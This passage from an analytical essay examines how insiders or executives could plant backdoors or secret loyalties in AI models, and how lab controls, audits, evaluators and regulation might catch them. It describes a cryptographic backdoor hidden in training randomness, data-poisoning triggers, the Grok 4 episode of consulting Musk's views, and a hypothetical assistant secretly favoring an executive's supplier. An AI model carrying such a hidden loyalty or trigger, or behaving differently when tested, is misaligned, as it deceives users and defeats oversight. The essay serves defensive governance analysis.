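The more alarming result holds even if the tester has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It covers much simpler models, with a single layer of internal units whose weights the trainer draws at random. Training adjusts only the final step, which combines the units' outputs.

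In one version, each unit passes its input through a cosine wave. The dishonest trainer draws the random weights so that they contain a regular pattern along a secret direction. Without knowing the direction, nobody can efficiently distinguish these weights from ordinary random ones, assuming that certain problems about lattices (grids of points) are as hard as cryptographers believe. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every wave by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, each unit's output changes sign. A total score of −0.8, meaning "reject", becomes about 0.8, meaning "approve".

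The trainer in this example follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Publishing the numbers afterwards doesn't reveal the tampering, because they look random.

#### What the theorem leaves open for a lab

Today's language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their fully hidden backdoor could survive such training. They showed that a signature-based backdoor can, because anyone can rebuild a network so that it doesn't change under further training by the usual method. But rebuilding the network this way adds a layer, which staff could notice.

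Unlike the bank in the example, a lab can also control who chooses the random numbers used in training. The proof depends on the trainer choosing them, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the verifier supply them or several parties generate them together. Inside a company, a second team could choose the seed, generate the starting weights from it and compare their hash with that of the file the run loaded. Weights with a planted pattern look random, but their hash would not match.

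*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an insider who can only poison the data can't get this kind of protection. The proof covers backdoors that enter a model solely through the answers attached to its training examples. If training can teach the model the rule that decides what counts as a trigger, a defender with the weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule.

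He tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, the input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the models applied the rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, the models and the defenders both stayed at about 50 percent accuracy, no better than guessing.

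Kaneko acknowledges that the proof has a large practical gap, because the defender needs examples already labeled as triggers. A lab with the whole training record has the poisoned examples but doesn't know which they are. The record is still useful. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that monitoring the training data caught poisoned examples that questioning the finished model mostly missed. But their most diluted mixture was about 3 percent poison, and the monitoring became less precise as the share fell. In a billion documents, 250 poisoned ones would be 0.000025 percent.

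Kaneko notes that cryptographic backdoors use other routes, such as the random numbers or direct edits to the weights. Researchers have already built cryptographic circuits into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A developer that stops its engineers from writing to the weights or choosing the seed therefore blocks both kinds of tampering and leaves an insider with a method for which no one has proved that detection is infeasible.

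### Banerjee's case for the defenders

Dave Banerjee, who wrote *AI Integrity* with Onni Aarne, argued in May 2026 that defenders have several built-in advantages against secret loyalties. He claims only that secret loyalties are an easier problem than misalignment, in which a model picks up harmful aims that nobody intended, but his reasons are still worth testing against an insider.

A secret loyalty has to serve somebody, and Banerjee thinks the list of candidates is short. He counts about 25 high-priority names, such as senior officials of hostile states and heads of AI companies, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. Software could hold 200 test conversations about each of 2,000 people, or 400,000 in all. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* makes a similar argument. But when Lamerton and Roger told their auditors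 which politician their models secretly favored, detection improved yet remained low. A list of names also doesn't help against a backdoor that weakens one customer's software.

Defenders who are as skilled as the attacker and have as much computing power can also plant loyalties themselves, study the traces and search for the same traces in real models. Banerjee calls this possible rather than likely, which seems right because the stealthier whale backdoor removed the traces that two of the three comparisons relied on. He adds that the attacker needs some way to check that the loyalty took hold, and defenders might find the same check. If the backdoor is cryptographic, though, only somebody with the key can run that check.

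Banerjee expects attackers to have AI systems do the difficult work, so a company could watch what its employees ask those systems to do. This is inexpensive and sensible, but an employee needs no help to edit a prompt or write 250 documents, and she could use a public model at home. Some researchers plant hidden behaviors legitimately to test auditors, so the company would have to compare such requests with a list of approved experiments. Otherwise, the insider could pass hers off as research.

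Rival companies' models offer another check, because one insider is unlikely to corrupt models at several companies at once. If three models reviewed the same code, two might catch flaws that the third had inserted. Poisoned public text could reach several developers, though an insider's private dataset would not. The check fails if one company's model becomes so much better that the others can't judge its work, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead.

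Finally, a company that catches an insider can dismiss her and repeat the training without her, just as a bank can dismiss a rogue trader. But the company needs reliable logs to identify who made the change, and a state that loses one recruit can look for another.

Later training might also wear away a planted loyalty. Banerjee imagines an attacker who acts in the ninth month of a year-long run and has to hope that the loyalty survives the last three. Waiting until the end would improve her chances, although companies often continue training after release. This risk is the closest parallel in his argument to a trader's growing loss, but it may be small, since Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors can survive standard safety training.

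### Who could act as the counterparty

If a second team inside the company keeps its own copy of the training record, it can prove what went into a model, much as another bank's record proves what a trade was. But the other bank loses money if the record is wrong, while the second team has the same employer as the people it checks and may want the same launch to succeed. Paying the second team for its checking and never for releases, as CEBS asks of banks' control staff, would help a little.

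Outside evaluators have their own reputations to protect. They could keep the hash of each approved model and their own copy of its test answers, so the developer couldn't quietly revise either. Developers are reluctant to hand over weights, but the method Kocher and colleagues used needs only output scores, so a developer could let evaluators query the old and new models side by side without releasing the weights.

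Customers come closest to a real counterparty because they suffer the harm. A bank that uses a coding assistant can save every request and reply. Suppose two banks each save 10,000 pieces of code, and the same scanning program finds flaws in 300 pieces at one bank and 200 at the other. Chance alone would almost never produce that gap, but the banks may have asked for different kinds of code. They would need to send the assistant some identical requests before accusing anybody. They would also have to share information they normally keep secret.

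A developer can set dates for re-examining a model, even though a model has no settlement date in the banking sense. A backdoor in a saved copy of the weights stays there even after the insider has left the company. If the developer stores every released model with its checkpoints and examines them again each year with that year's methods, an insider has to hide her change from tests that nobody has invented yet. She can't replace the change with a new one, as a trader can cancel an invented trade and book another.

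## Changes ordered by senior management, and checks from outside

The engineer in the earlier examples had to hide her change from her managers. If a senior manager orders a change, the approvals, manifests and test reports will all be in order, because the people who produce them work for him. Any single department in a bank has the same weakness, so banks have some checkers report to people outside the trading business. Regulators also check the bank from outside.

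### Who a bank's checkers answer to

Suppose the head of a bank's trading business wants to keep a losing position that exceeds its limit. He can order his traders to hold it, but he can't order the risk officers to raise the limit, because they report to a chief risk officer who doesn't work for him. Compliance staff, who check that the bank obeys the law, also have their own chief. Internal auditors, who test whether all these controls work, report to the board of directors. If the chief executive pressures them, they can go to the board, which can dismiss him.

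Bank regulators add an outside check that the bank can't dismiss. The largest American banks have examiners assigned to them all year. A regulator can demand documents, restrict the bank's business or impose a fine.

In November 2012 Britain's Financial Services Authority fined UBS 29.7 million pounds for the weak controls that had let a trader in London, Kweku Adoboli, lose 2.3 billion dollars. According to the regulator's notice, nobody was disciplined when the desk broke its risk limits, and nobody properly investigated a sharp rise in its profits. UBS had separated its operations staff from its traders on paper, but the staff who supported the desk saw their main job as helping it to trade efficiently.

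The fine was only about 2 percent of the trading loss, and Knight Capital's 12 million dollar settlement with the SEC was under 3 percent of Knight's loss. Fines that small can be enough for a bank, which has already lost its own money through poor controls. An AI developer that alters its model may lose nothing, since the harm falls on its users, so a fine would have to provide more of the incentive to maintain good controls.

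### What the fraud figures show about rank

ACFE's 2026 survey of fraud examiners breaks down the cases by the fraudster's position. The remaining 2 percent of fraudsters held other positions.

| Position | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Managers | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owners and executives | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

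Executives' frauds lasted about three times as long as employees' but cost more than nine times as much. Late detection therefore explains only part of the difference in cost. Executives probably also take more each month, because they have access to more money.

The examiners named an override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19 percent of all cases, and the share was 19 or 20 percent at every rank, including executives. They blamed a "poor tone at the top" for 20 percent of executives' frauds, compared with 7 percent of all frauds. Each examiner could name only one main weakness, so some may have recorded an executive's override as poor tone at the top.

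These figures include owners of small firms, who may have had few controls to override, making them a rough guide to what the head of a large AI company could do. If executives are better at hiding fraud, the survey understates how often they commit it and how long it lasts.

### Executives as insiders at an AI company

Banerjee and Aarne single out executives among the insiders who might tamper with a model. They worry most about a period when one company's models suddenly become much more capable. A chief executive or chief technology officer could then plant a secret loyalty in a model and use it to sway public opinion, or have AI agents pursue their own interests. Executives often have the authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the people who review them. Banerjee and Aarne add that junior researchers are also a risk,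 because they handle the data and weights directly and attract less attention.

Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen have been cited as precedents, and Volkswagen's case is the closest to a backdoor. Software in its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company's own approval process gave no protection because insiders had installed the software on purpose. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose it by fitting measuring equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Similarly, an evaluator who wants to catch something a developer has hidden should test the model that customers use, without announcing which requests are tests.

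An executive still needs people to carry out his orders, and any of them might refuse or talk. That protection is weakening as AI agents take over the work. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic's monitoring software flags one or two of every thousand transcripts of agents' work, about 100,000 a week, and people read about 50 of those. The chance that a person reads any particular transcript is therefore about one in a million. An executive who gave an agent an improper order would have few human witnesses.

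People still decide whether to release a model, but those people are senior staff. Pistillo and colleagues list chief executives, chief scientists, the officers in charge of safety policies, and safety committees. If the chief executive wants the change, the person who most needs checking may also give the final approval.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, xAI's newest model, sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. When he asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts about it. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that when asked whether people should colonize Mars, Grok began with Musk's latest posts and gave Musk's view as its main answer. A question about the best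 type of mango produced no such search.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is probably a reference to Grok 4.

xAI explained the behavior in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 15 July. When somebody asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. It knew that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI rewrote the system prompt to require answers based on Grok's own "independent analysis". Two days earlier it had announced that it was also working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

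Willison thought the behavior was probably unintended, and the evidence mostly supports him. The published prompt did not mention Musk's opinions, and it told Grok to find sources representing all sides of a contentious subject. When users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, it gave a longer answer with a range of sources. The searches also appeared in the reasoning that users could read, which makes a deliberately hidden loyalty less likely.

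But such a preference could also come from training. The Decoder noted that xAI hadn't published a system card, a document describing how a developer trained and tested a model. Outsiders couldn't check whether Grok's training had rewarded answers that agreed with Musk. They had been in the same position after February's prompt change. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed that change on a former OpenAI employee who hadn't absorbed xAI's culture.

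If xAI's account is right, a model can come to favor its owner without anyone ordering it. Evaluators should therefore test whether a model favors the company's leaders even when they don't suspect those leaders of wrongdoing.

### Authorized but undisclosed

Dual authorization catches unauthorized changes, which break the company's rules, but it does not catch authorized changes that deceive people outside the company because they are not disclosed.

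Suppose the chief executive of a company that runs a shopping assistant has invested in one of the suppliers it recommends. He tells the head of product that the assistant should favor this supplier. An engineer adds the instruction to the prompt, and a colleague approves it. Staff sign the new manifest, and the running prompt matches it. An evaluator finds that recommendations of the supplier have risen from 10 to 14 percent of relevant answers, but sees from the declared purpose that this is intended. When the engineer goes on leave, her stand-in keeps the instruction because it is part of the job. The change passes every control, and millions of customers get advice that they wrongly believe is impartial.

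Companies can also make unusual changes openly. In 2024 Anthropic amplified the part of one Claude model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, so the model brought the bridge into almost every answer. Anthropic announced the experiment as Golden Gate Claude and explained how it worked, so users were not misled.

Developers can't announce every change. According to Platformer, a reviewer who read Claude's 17,000-word system prompt found many small corrections, including a line saying that Trump was president. A more practical rule would require developers to announce any change that makes a model favor the company, its executives or somebody who pays it. American advertising rules similarly require people who are paid to recommend a product to disclose the payment.

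Political bias is harder to regulate. Banerjee and Aarne observe that newspapers and social networks already enforce editorial policies, and that the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is blurred. An owner may be entitled to have his chatbot argue for low taxes, as he could with a newspaper. But readers usually know a newspaper's leanings and can allow for them, while users can't do this with a chatbot if its owner has told them it is neutral.

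### How far each remedy binds

Several remedies could expose an order from senior management. They differ mostly in who can make the company comply, as the table shows for early December 2026.

| Remedy | What holds the company to it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit that reports to the board | The board, and the EU's code of practice in a looser form | Researchers proposed it in 2023 and 2025 |
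| Published prompts | The company's own promise | xAI and Anthropic publish theirs |
| Whistleblower protection | State law, for a narrow set of dangers | California's law took effect in January 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | A contract | Evaluators began work at Anthropic in October, and OpenAI signed agreements in November |
| White House accord | Nothing legally enforceable | The first deadline is 31 December 2026 |
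| Illinois's audit requirement | State law | It applies from 2028 |

#### An internal audit function

In 2023 Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued that AI developers need internal auditors like those at banks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what these auditors could examine at three levels. Model-level audits cover how the model behaves, system-level audits cover protections such as access controls and logs, and governance-level audits cover who makes decisions, including release gates and overrides.

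Governance audits matter most when senior management orders the change. An auditor could list every occasion in the past quarter when a manager overruled an evaluator or used emergency access, pick 20 at random, and ask for the written reason and the name of whoever agreed. She would not need to understand the model's weights. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest of the three kinds of audit, the least disruptive and the slowest to go out of date. They found little evidence that outside checks on AI developers currently cover governance.

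Annual audits would be too infrequent, because developers release a major model about every 110 days. Each audit would cover three releases, and the oldest might have been in use for most of a year. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking different things at different intervals. They also favor a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists, since an entirely internal team may be less independent and an entirely external one would take sensitive information out of the company.

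The auditors' independence depends on the board's independence. Schuett expected difficulty at companies run by their founders. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director who sides with an auditor against him. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company can appoint a majority of the directors. An internal auditor would have more protection there if the trust were willing to use its power.

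The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make somebody responsible for checking how they manage severe risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. But the companies choose who does the checking, and the requirement is about severe risks, so it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that favors its owner's investments.

#### Employees who speak up

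Staff who receive an improper order are the most likely to expose it. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds in ACFE's survey. Employees supplied 55 percent of those tips, exposing roughly a quarter of all the frauds, and customers and vendors supplied another 32 percent of the tips.

California's frontier AI law protects employees who assess or manage safety risks and report a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. It might protect an engineer who reported a backdoor in a model that runs power stations, but almost certainly not one who reported that the chief executive had told her to favor his supplier.

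Contact with outside evaluators is particularly delicate. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and such fear is enough to stop tips whichever side is right.

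People who raise concerns in banking have stronger protection. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about 642,000 pounds, which he had to pay himself, for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter criticizing one of his hires.

#### Published prompts

Publishing a prompt doesn't prove that the company uses it, but a company that publishes one prompt and secretly uses another has made a false statement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a voluntary promise can become partly binding once a company makes it publicly. The FTC has opened an investigation of leading AI companies that covers unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that promises nothing runs less risk, which gives lawyers a reason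 to advise against publishing.

#### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. On 15 October Anthropic began giving that access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the companies they examine.

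Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that the comparison worked against Anthropic. He noted that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, while METR's team has six people, who would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Suzu Labs sells security services, but the difference in team size supports his point.

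The evaluators also have to be free to publish what they find. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people it spoke to, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over the evaluators' reports. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it only removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose any major cuts. The companies have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival. But the details of a training run can be both a trade secret and evidence that somebody tampered with it.

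OpenAI signed its agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and judged that the agreements plausibly met the White House accord. But he argued that they fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access, and hoped OpenAI would treat them as a first step.

An evaluator with full access may still not look for changes ordered by senior management. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators OpenAI chose, concerns models that covertly subvert their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. But a model that secretly favors the chief executive's investments on his orders is doing what its developer intended. To catch this, evaluators would need a contract that lets them compare the model's behavior with what the company tells its users.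 The company also chooses its evaluators, so unlike a bank with its examiners, it can decline to renew the contract of one who asks awkward questions.

#### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord asks each company for four layers of control, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee reviews the auditors' reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

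On paper, the accord's arrangement closely resembles a bank's, but the accord imposes no penalties, assigns no agency to check compliance, and doesn't specify what the auditors must test.

On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then. Journalists and shareholders can check whether a company met these dates.

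The accord has the same gap as the evaluators' contracts. Its controls are meant to ensure that the technology behaves as intended, but senior managers decide what behavior is intended. An auditor could therefore confirm that every control worked without learning that the intended behavior was improper. The board committee could close this gap by asking each year for a signed list of every instruction that makes a model favor a particular person, company or party. An executive could lie on the list, but the directors would have the lie in writing, and the engineers who carried out the order could contradict it.

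#### Illinois's audit requirement

Illinois will legally require outside audits from 2028, so a developer won't be able to drop them when a report is unwelcome. How much the audits could reveal about orders from senior management depends on what auditors have to examine. An audit that checks only whether a company follows its own published safety policy would not expose a secret preference that the policy never mentions.

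The Illinois requirement could also be overturned before 2028. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. If a court struck down the requirement, developers would face only the audits they had agreed to, on terms they had negotiated.
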